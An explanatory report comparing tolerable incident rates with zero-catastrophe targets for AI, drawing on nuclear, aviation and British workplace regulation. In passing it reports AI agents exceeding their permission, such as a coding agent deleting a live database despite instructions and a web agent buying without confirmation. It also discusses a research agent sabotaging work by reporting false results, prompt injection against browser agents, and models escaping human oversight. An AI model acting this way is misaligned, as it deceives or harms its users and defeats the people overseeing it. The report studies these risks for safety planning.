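# Tolerable incident rates and zero-catastrophe targets as goals for AI safety

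## Two kinds of safety goal

A safety goal is a limit that the people responsible for a hazardous technology set on the harm they will accept from it. Engineers and regulators used such limits for aircraft, reactors, roads and chemical plants long before artificial intelligence (AI) needed them. Some safety goals are tolerable rates, which people set when they accept that failures will continue but want to limit how often they happen. Others are zero-catastrophe targets, which allow no disasters of a particular kind. AI needs both kinds of goal, because an assistant that edits code and issues refunds for millions of people will make small mistakes every day, and the same technology might one day contribute to an irreversible disaster.

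### Risk, incidents and catastrophes

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the word in this sense. *Name it to tame it*, a short guide from the OECD, gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby because it would hurt more people.

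A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools to create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a system from causing harm, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025.

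An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its permitted limits, on a scale that society can absorb and repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, bought something without the user's confirmation. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a permission check blocking an order to wipe a hospital's only copy of its records.

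A catastrophe is harm so large or irreversible that nobody can treat it as one of a series to learn from. Laws and company policies draw the line in different places. The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) has a similar category, the "AI disaster", which is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope from its own resources. Unlike this report, the paper counts disasters as a subset of incidents, and it reserves "incident" for actual harm, so a near miss is a "hazard". Keeping incidents and catastrophes separate makes it easier to discuss what one reveals about the other. A catastrophe can also build up over several events, just as the paper allows for small incidents that add up to a serious one.

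The base rate is how often incidents occur per unit of use or time, such as per million tasks or per year. Calculating it requires a denominator, which public data on AI mostly lack. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents and 18 from its own evaluations, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The catalogue doesn't give the total number of tasks agents performed over the same period, so it cannot be used to calculate a base rate. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not report. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks.

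Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from rare, very severe outcomes. The name refers to the thin far end of a graph that plots the probability of outcomes against their severity.

### What each goal requires

A tolerable rate is a limit on the number of incidents of a given kind per unit of use or time, which a regulator, a company or the public accepts on stated conditions. Another incident is not a failure unless it pushes the rate above the limit, and the operator can correct a failure by bringing the rate back down.

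A zero-catastrophe target has the form "no catastrophe of this kind". A single such event breaches it, whatever the rate of smaller incidents, and good average performance afterwards does not undo the breach. "Zero" describes what the operator is willing to accept, not the probability of a catastrophe. No company could truthfully promise zero probability, because releasing a frontier model necessarily means accepting some risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes. The paper gives the example of a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon. It proposes that regulators and companies define a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity may not go ahead as planned. Because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use alone, the paper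 recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

Both goals can apply to one system at once. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people would not accept it happening even once. He imagines an agent that goes through a series of episodes, earning a reward between 0 and 1 in each. If a catastrophe occurs in any real episode, the agent has failed outright, however much reward it has collected. Christiano therefore judges a training method by two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward assuming no such failure.

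His example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. Under the definitions above, this would be an incident, because it is terrible but does not overwhelm a society. The formal treatment applies to harms of any scale, so someone still has to choose which outcomes must never happen.

Rabanser and colleagues kept frequency and severity apart when they measured real agents, running 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They recorded how often an agent broke a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and separately how bad the breach was when it did, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is one minus the product of the two:

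safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A product of this kind can give very different agents the same score. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in one task out of 100, and another commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 400. Both score 0.9975, although few customers would consider them equivalent. The severity scale also stops at 1, so a wiped database counts as much as anything worse. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

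Frequency and severity should be measured separately, because violations can become less frequent while severe ones persist. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most recent frontier models break rules much less often than earlier ones, but high-severity violations still occur. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common failure. These customer service failures are far from catastrophic, but even here a falling violation rate does not show how severe the remaining violations are.

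### An agent service with 10,000 incidents a year

Suppose a company runs an agent service that performs one billion tasks a year, and the agent causes minor harm in one of every 100,000 tasks, for example by refunding the wrong customer, overwriting a file, or sending a private message to the wrong address. The company would have 10,000 incidents a year, or about 27 a day.

That may be a reasonable rate to tolerate, even though it sounds like a lot. The company could compensate the people affected, publish its figures and reduce the number each year. A regulator might well decide that the service does more good than harm on those terms.

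The figure of 10,000 counts only minor incidents. Suppose each task also carries an independent one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a billion tasks a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%, which almost anyone would find intolerable. Yet in about nine years out of ten, the company's records would show only the usual 10,000 minor incidents, just like the records of a service with no such risk. Halving the minor incidents to 5,000 would leave the 9.5% unchanged unless minor incidents and catastrophes had a common cause. Sometimes they do, and then addressing that cause reduces both.

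### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a system's average behaviour is an adequate measure of its safety depends on how much harm a single action can do. Christiano gave this idea its standard form in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour matters, taken over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, developers continue training it on its recent decisions, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. The definition excludes any situation in which AI systems could quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

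Christiano also states the condition mathematically. Let ρ (rho) be the most value that any one decision can lose. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the system on the results of a given decision, and let T be the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total performance to fall short of a perfectly aligned system's by at most a constant multiple of

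ρ × k × √T

The bound on the total shortfall grows with the square root of T, so with a hundred times as many decisions it is only ten times as large, and the bound on the average shortfall per decision drops to a tenth. Learning from mistakes therefore works, provided the mistakes made in the meantime are tolerable. Whether they are depends on the product ρk, which is the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it.

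The agent service illustrates the proviso. If the company retrains its agent daily, k is about 2.7 million tasks. If no task can lose more than $10, ρk is about $27 million, which a large firm could survive losing even if every task that day went as badly as possible. But if a single task could cause a trillion dollars of damage, ρk is at least a trillion dollars even if the company retrains after every task. The setting is then high-stakes, meaning that one failure can be irrecoverable, and no retraining schedule can change that. The company would have to limit what the agent can do or make sure in advance that it never causes such a failure.

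Even for low stakes, mathematicians can prove a bound of this sort for standard training methods only when the training problem is convex, a convenient mathematical property. Training neural networks, the kind of model behind modern AI, is not a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them and gives reasons, but no proof.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, applies this distinction to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The proposed training method would, if several unproved assumptions hold, limit the agent's mistakes to a small fraction of its actions. Whether that is enough depends on how many bad actions a successful sabotage takes. Suppose the agent performs 10,000 actions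 in one session and at most one in 1,000 is bad (again invented figures), so it can take at most ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that it uses every error to the worst possible effect. Even so, it could not carry out a sabotage that takes 100 bad actions, but the limit would not prevent one that takes a single bad action. To stop the agent from saving up errors across sessions, they would run it in an offline data centre and reset everything between sessions.

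Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where one bad action can cause a catastrophe and retraining comes too late to help. They also doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems could be kept to low-stakes settings. They hope that early systems could be, under careful restrictions, and that these systems could do useful safety research in the meantime.

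A low-stakes setting does not guarantee safety either, because limiting the average error rate protects people only if they can recognise the errors. Christiano describes a world with so many checks that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He warns that things could still go badly wrong there if people did not understand what the AI systems were doing, because each step would look harmless and nobody would correct it.

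The company in the illustration may not know whether its setting is low-stakes. An agent that can only issue refunds of up to $10 is in a low-stakes setting. If the same agent is also connected to the control software of a power grid, the stakes may no longer be low. Both deployments could have the same record for years, with 10,000 small incidents annually, each repaired and paid for, and the managers of both would have good reason to be pleased with their base rate. When does meeting the first goal, a tolerable rate of incidents, give false comfort about the second, that a catastrophe must never happen?

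## How tolerable rates are set

To set a tolerable rate, people have to decide which harms to count, over what period and among whom. A system can then meet the rate while posing a danger they didn't count. Regulators of older technologies have argued about these choices since the 1960s, and most of the ideas now proposed for AI come from those debates.

### Risks people already accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in the journal *Science*. He used accident statistics to estimate how much risk the public would accept in return for a given benefit. For activities such as driving, flying, skiing and using electricity, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the value of the activity to each participant. He assumed that society had already reached an acceptable balance between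 risk and benefit by trial and error. On that assumption, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed ones that bring a similar benefit.

Economists call this method revealed preference. It can mislead because people may put up with a risk they don't approve of, either because they don't know about it or because they can't avoid it. Psychologists who questioned people directly also found Starr's distinction too simple. In the surveys that Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein ran for *Facts and Fears* (1980) and related studies, people's views of a hazard also depended on how much they dreaded it and whether it could kill many people at once.

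Koessler and colleagues reviewed several industries and found that regulators mostly seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. Few regulators outside shipping appear to have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

### Three bands of risk

The standard British account is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. It divides risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable, and the activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable, because people treat risks of that size as trivial in daily life. A risk in the middle band is tolerable, which means people accept it for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone assesses it properly and reviews it periodically, and that the operator keeps it "as low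 as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

ALARP requires the operator to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they save. Suppose a safety valve would cost a plant £3 million and prevent harm worth £1 million (invented figures). An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve, but under ALARP the operator might well have to install it, because a cost three times the benefit is not obviously grossly excessive. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who call the principle vague and say it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

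HSE also gives numbers for the boundaries, expressed as a person's risk of death per year. The line between broadly acceptable and tolerable is one in a million. HSE chose it because it is tiny compared with the background risk of dying, which averages about one in 100 per year over a lifetime, and because electricity imposes a risk of about that size while saving many more lives than it takes. The line between tolerable and unacceptable for workers is one in 1,000, about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. The limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society" is one in 10,000, which was roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident when HSE first proposed it.

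The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, for example, the annual risk of death in British construction was one in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. An operator who only stays under the limit has done much less than the law expects, and most of the pressure to improve comes from the requirement to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE is even stricter about risks that do not yet exist. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's annual risk of death would exceed ten in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission costs much less than making an existing estate safe. Similarly, an AI developer can reduce risks more easily before it releases a model that anyone can download and keep than afterwards.

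### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no numerical safety goals when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. It judged plants by a standard of "no undue risk" without saying how much risk remained. After a presidential commission asked the NRC to state its objectives more clearly, the agency spent several years on proposals and adopted its goals in 1986. Hossein Nourbakhsh tells this history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

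The NRC's safety goals for nuclear plants set limits relative to other risks people face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the first limit would be one in two million per year. The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it.

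Deaths outside a plant are hard to predict, so the NRC also considered limits on events inside it. A trial version of the goals in 1983 limited large-scale core melts to less than one per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had proposed the same figure for serious core damage. It reasoned that, with the number of reactors it expected, an accident like Three Mile Island would then happen about once in several decades. The NRC dropped the core-melt figure from its final goals but proposed a guideline limiting the next stage of an accident, a large release of radioactive material, to less than one per million reactor-years. These intermediate limits resemble capability thresholds for AI, since experts can assess a reactor core or a model's abilities more easily than the harm that might follow.

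The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour, which US regulators apply to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely to a landing. The calculation started from accident records. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for some 10% of those, or one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. Engineers then assumed, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the total by 100 gives each condition a limit of one per billion hours. Engineers calculate it as an average probability per flight hour, a method covered in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance,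 *AC 25.1309-1B*.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the total crash rate can exceed one per billion hours. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year (an illustrative figure), 100 conditions, each exactly at the limit, would cause five accidents a year.

### Many deaths at once

A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people may die together. A chemical plant could expose every neighbour to an acceptable risk and still be able to kill the whole neighbourhood in one accident. Regulators therefore use an F-N curve, which shows, for each number N, how often accidents kill N or more people. The curve slopes downwards because larger accidents are rarer, and regulators draw a limit line that it may not rise above.

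HSE based its limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. After a study of the risks and subsequent improvements, ministers judged the remaining danger to the surrounding population just tolerable. HSE generalised that judgment into a rule that an accident killing 50 or more people at any single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. It warned that the rule might not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam.

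A regulator also has to decide how steeply the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises. On a proportional line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Dutch nuclear regulators require it to be 100 times rarer. Their limit, which Koessler and colleagues quote, is a probability of 10⁻⁵/N² per year for 10 × N deaths. The table compares this limit with a proportional line that starts from the same point.

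| Deaths in one accident | Proportional limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Supporters of a steeper line point out that a large accident does damage beyond the deaths it causes. The NRC noted in 1986 that severe core damage could force evacuations, contaminate property and erode public confidence in nuclear power. In 1980, its advisory committee had proposed giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, to give operators a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe. The committee's coefficient was a mild 1.2. Used as an exponent, it makes 1,000 deaths in one accident count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. Estimates also tend to be least reliable for the rarest accidents,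 which is another reason for a margin of safety.

The opposing view is that a government should save as many lives as it can with the money it has. A steep line may lead it to spend money on preventing rare disasters when the same sum would prevent more deaths on ordinary building sites. For losses that money can compensate for, a proportional line seems reasonable, and General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed one for property damage in 1981. Regulators have not agreed on an answer for deaths. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

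Two hypothetical technologies show why the slope matters. Technology A kills one person at a time, ten times a year, while technology B kills 10,000 people at once, on average once in 1,000 years. Both average ten deaths a year, so a regulator who looked only at the average would treat them alike.

After 50 years, A will have killed about 500 people. B has a 99.9% chance of getting through any one year without an accident, so its chance of having no accidents in 50 years is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. In that case, anyone who compares the two records will conclude that B is far safer, but in the other 5% of cases B will have killed at least 10,000 people.

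Regulators with F-N limits would treat A and B differently if they knew B's true frequency. B is intolerable under HSE's criterion because its frequency, one in 1,000 per year, is five times the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It is 100 million times the Dutch limit. With the American committee's coefficient, B would count as about 63 deaths a year, compared with ten for A. Whether A is tolerable depends on how many people are at risk. If ten million people are at risk, ten deaths a year give each person an annual risk of one in a million, which is on the boundary of HSE's broadly acceptable band. If only 10,000 are at risk, each person's annual risk is one in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public.

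### Rates and totals

The aviation limit is set per flight hour, so the number of accidents it permits grows with traffic. The same is true of any limit per unit of use, which matters for a technology whose use is growing quickly.

The agent service described earlier had 10,000 minor incidents a year. Suppose its incident rate falls tenfold, from one per 100,000 tasks to one per million, while use grows a hundredfold, to 100 billion tasks a year. The company can truthfully advertise a tenfold improvement, but the public suffers 100,000 incidents a year, ten times as many as before. The yearly chance of catastrophe also rises, even if the chance per task falls tenfold, from one in ten billion to one in 100 billion. The expected number of catastrophes goes from 0.1 to 1 a year, and the chance of at least one goes from 9.5% to 63%.

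A customer deciding whether to give the agent a task needs the incident rate per task, while a government needs the yearly total because its hospitals and courts have to deal with every incident. A company that publishes only the rate per task may therefore satisfy its customers while the burden on everyone else grows.

Dividing a risk into categories can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An AI developer with separate limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks would also have to add them up, or it could meet every limit while its total risk was too high. A twelve-month period for measuring risk would fit a company's planning cycle, but it could miss the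 harm from a biological weapon, which someone using a model might need several years to develop.

### Error budgets and published failure rates

Software companies have long managed their services using tolerable failure rates, which they call error budgets. Google's engineers popularised the practice in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. A team first sets a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over three months. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, so if the service receives a billion requests in that time, a million may fail. While some of the budget remains, developers may keep releasing new features, although each release risks causing failures. Once the budget runs out, releases stop until the service is back within its target.

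An error budget works almost in the opposite way to ALARP. Under ALARP, an operator whose risk is already below the limit must keep reducing it while the cost is reasonable, whereas a software team below its limit may use the remaining allowance to release faster or test less. This is sensible when a failure means that a user has to reload a web page, but less so when a failure might be irreversible, because the budget counts every failed request equally, whatever depended on it. Google's engineers recognized this when they called 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but named pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions.

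AI companies publish some of the figures that an error budget would need. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week.

Those figures describe users in distress, not how often the model failed them. A closer measure of failure is OpenAI's test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the remaining 9% does not apply to ordinary conversations. But if the model mishandled even a hypothetical 1% of conversations with people at risk, about 12,000 people a week would get a bad answer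 at a dangerous moment.

Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email to try to make an AI agent obey them. In August 2025 the company reported that these attacks succeeded against its browser agent 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said that this was still a meaningful risk.

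Neither company named a rate it would regard as good enough alongside these figures, and no regulator seems to have named one for them. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it. They found that AI developers mostly govern themselves. A rate published without a limit is useful information about a product, but it is not yet a tolerable rate because nobody has agreed to accept it.

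### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues want governments and companies to start setting such limits for the most severe risks. They prefer that regulators do it, because companies have weaker incentives to count harm to other people.

Advocates of risk thresholds argue that a model's capabilities are an incomplete measure of harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold limits harm itself, which is what the public cares about. It can also measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which can keep a company from spending heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one. Companies that commit to a limit in advance are more likely to act on their risk estimates, and will find it harder to decide that whatever risk a model carries is acceptable once it is ready to sell. Because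 a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can replace today's methods when better ones appear.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Few incidents have occurred, and the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood. Information is also scattered, since companies know how people use their models but governments know more about terrorists. A second objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that their makers cannot foresee. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, such as single events that cause large-scale harm.

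They take more seriously the worry that a threshold encourages low estimates, because a company that needs a number below the limit can usually find assumptions that produce one. As a partial remedy, they suggest outside assessors, or separate assessors for each stage of an attack who never see the overall estimate. They concede that people will disagree about how much to value a life or how cautious to be, but companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model, even if they avoid the debate.

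They advise relying mainly on capability thresholds, but risk thresholds can still help a company decide where to set them. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack (all the figures here are invented). Analysts believe that 20 groups a year will attempt one, and that a model able to troubleshoot laboratory work would raise each group's chance of success by one in 1,000. Across all 20 groups, that adds about two percentage points to the yearly chance, or 200 times the limit. The company therefore makes laboratory troubleshooting a capability threshold, and won't release a model with that ability unless safeguards block at least 99.5% of the added risk.

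With this method, the company can justify where it sets the threshold and why it demands 99.5% rather than 90%. The method also shows how much depends on guesswork. If 200 groups try instead of 20, the same safeguards leave the risk at ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them, until estimates improve. For example, a company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out further tests.

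### Whose harm, and who can count it

A single rate makes sense only if the harms it covers are comparable. HSE admits that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for irreversible effects on future generations. In 1980 the NRC's advisers discussed the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland, but proposed no limit because they had no sound basis for one. AI incidents are at least as varied, ranging from a wrong refund to a leaked diagnosis or careless advice to someone who is suicidal, so a company should set a separate rate for each kind. Some people would go further and say that avoiding small harms, however many, could never justify a catastrophe.

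Consent makes tolerable rates harder to set for AI. HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public, partly because workers know about the danger and have some choice about facing it. A business that hires an AI agent is in a similar position, since it chose the service and benefits from it, but a stranger mentioned in an email that the agent misdirects did not choose the service and does not benefit from it. A catastrophe could reach people who have never used AI at all. Going by Starr's figures, they would probably demand a far stricter limit than AI's customers would.

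Averages can also hide a group that bears most of the risk. In the late 1990s, domestic and commercial gas killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in Britain, which is within HSE's broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which left their tenants, often young people, at much higher risk than average. An error rate across all ChatGPT users would likewise hide the higher risk to people in crisis.

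Error rates are easiest to measure when the errors are frequent and somebody notices them. For example, a company can log its agent's refunds and count the wrong ones. The rate of successful prompt injections is harder to measure because it depends on the attacker as much as on the system. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Proving that a rate is very low is harder still, even without an attacker.

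When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its trial safety goals in 1983, it left out deliberate harm through sabotage or the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It set no tolerable rate for them, but said it intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low.

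## What a zero-catastrophe target means and whether it can be defended

The NRC sets no permitted rate for sabotage and promises to do everything necessary, which comes close to a zero target, though it doesn't use the word "zero". Road authorities, building firms and AI campaigners use the word in at least four different senses. People who argue about whether zero is a sensible goal often have different meanings in mind.

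### Four meanings of zero

Taken literally, a zero-catastrophe target requires that a catastrophe be impossible. People can achieve this, if at all, only by giving up the activity that could cause one. A country without reactors will have no reactor accidents of its own, though fallout from a neighbour's accident may still reach it. Similarly, a company that stops developing AI does not rule out an AI catastrophe, because its rivals can carry on.

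A weaker meaning, which might be called practical zero, is a probability so low that nobody expects the event ever to occur. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is an example. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects similar limits from several industries. Excluding earthquakes and other extraordinary events, the American standard for buildings allows a house about seven chances in ten million per year of a sudden, widespread collapse, and a hospital one in ten million. Zamalloa-Chion concludes that under most such limits, failures "basically never happen", and those that do probably involve someone who ignored the standard.

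The total risk depends on how many things the limit covers, as with aviation's limit for each failure condition. A country with 100,000 buildings at the hospital limit should expect one collapse per century. If ten AI developers each meet a limit on extinction risk, the total risk to humanity can be up to ten times that limit.

A zero target can also be a commitment to keep reducing harm until none remains. Sweden adopted a road safety policy of this kind, Vision Zero, in 1997. According to the Swedish traffic research centre SAFER, its aim is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Any number of deaths above zero is unacceptable under the policy, though it includes no forecast that deaths will reach zero by a certain date. It resembles the ALARP standard (as low as reasonably practicable) but makes no allowance for cost.

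Finally, zero can mean a ban on activities that could cause the catastrophe. A red line forbids an act, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the estimated probability of disaster. A pause rule forbids further development until some condition is met. An inspector can check whether a system is connected to launch controls but cannot observe a probability of one in a billion. However, a badly drawn line can forbid harmless work, and a catastrophe may come from something nobody thought to forbid. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, an essay on an online forum, would ban any planned system that counts as dangerous unless the people who want to build it prove that their controls are fail-safe.

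### What AI proposals ask for

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the risk of human extinction from AI to be practically zero. In the 2025 press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year, and reasoned that the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported that he gave a figure of one in 100 million per year in testimony for a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and compared it with the background risk from asteroids. Russell is more relaxed about lesser harms, and has suggested that people might accept an AI system impersonating a human once a month.

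His starting point is stricter than the limits most nuclear regulators use. The limits Zamalloa-Chion lists for reactor core damage range from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per year. France and Russia do use one in ten million, but for a large release of radioactive material, which is a later and worse stage of an accident.

Other standards give very different limits. An extinction risk of one in a million per year would put each person exactly on HSE's line for a broadly acceptable risk, but it is 100 times the laxer of Russell's figures. HSE's rule for major industrial sites, which allows an accident killing 50 people once in 5,000 years, is much stricter. Scaled in proportion to eight billion deaths, it would give a limit of about one in 800 billion per year, although HSE never meant the rule to cover accidents that large. Russell's limit falls between the two and is best read as a judgement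 about the right order of magnitude.

Russell also said that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Multiplying his limits by those factors implies a present risk of about 0.1% per year, or 9.5% over a century. That is close to the 10% chance that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said 25% and Musk said 20%, but all of these figures are guesses.

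Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the risk before they build AI far more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, calls the probability that such a system escapes human control the "Compton constant". It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supported the first atomic bomb test in 1945 after concluding that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The paper gives his estimate as less than three in 100,000. A Guardian story copied in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives it as slightly less than one in three million, which is 90 times smaller. Engels, Baek and colleagues set no limit of their own for AI.

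In a first attempt at measurement, Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, including one where the stronger model hides a flaw in a program and the weaker one has to find it. They then estimated how well supervision would work in steps, with each model that passes supervising a slightly stronger one. For a gap in ability that would let the better of two chess players win about ten games in eleven, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, where a judge who guesses is right half the time, and between 9% and 14% in the other three. The games are much simpler than real supervision, so these results are not estimates of the Compton constant, but the failure rates they imply are very far from practical zero.

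The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable international bans by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggested banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. In October 2025 Russell and about 800 others signed a letter calling for a pause rule, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Altman and Amodei did not sign the letter, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pause commitment.

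Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, mix several meanings of a zero-catastrophe target. They want policies that prevent intolerable risks "from ever occurring", which, taken literally, would require zero probability. They also call these risks "absolute", because in their view no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Their practical advice is more modest. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that a model would cross well before it became a severe danger. For example, a model crosses their threshold for weapons of mass destruction when it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet and the scientific literature. They do not draw red lines for outcomes, and crossing a threshold may lead to stronger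 safeguards instead of a halt.

Their list of intolerable risks also includes discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption. A zero target is hard to apply to such harms because they build up over years, so no single event would breach it. A tolerable rate that falls over time would suit these harms better.

### The argument from irreversibility

The argument for a zero-catastrophe target has three premises: some AI catastrophes would be irreversible, a small risk becomes a large one if people take it often enough, and society would learn from the first catastrophe too late to prevent it. If all three are true, no steady rate of such catastrophes is acceptable, however low it looks in any one year.

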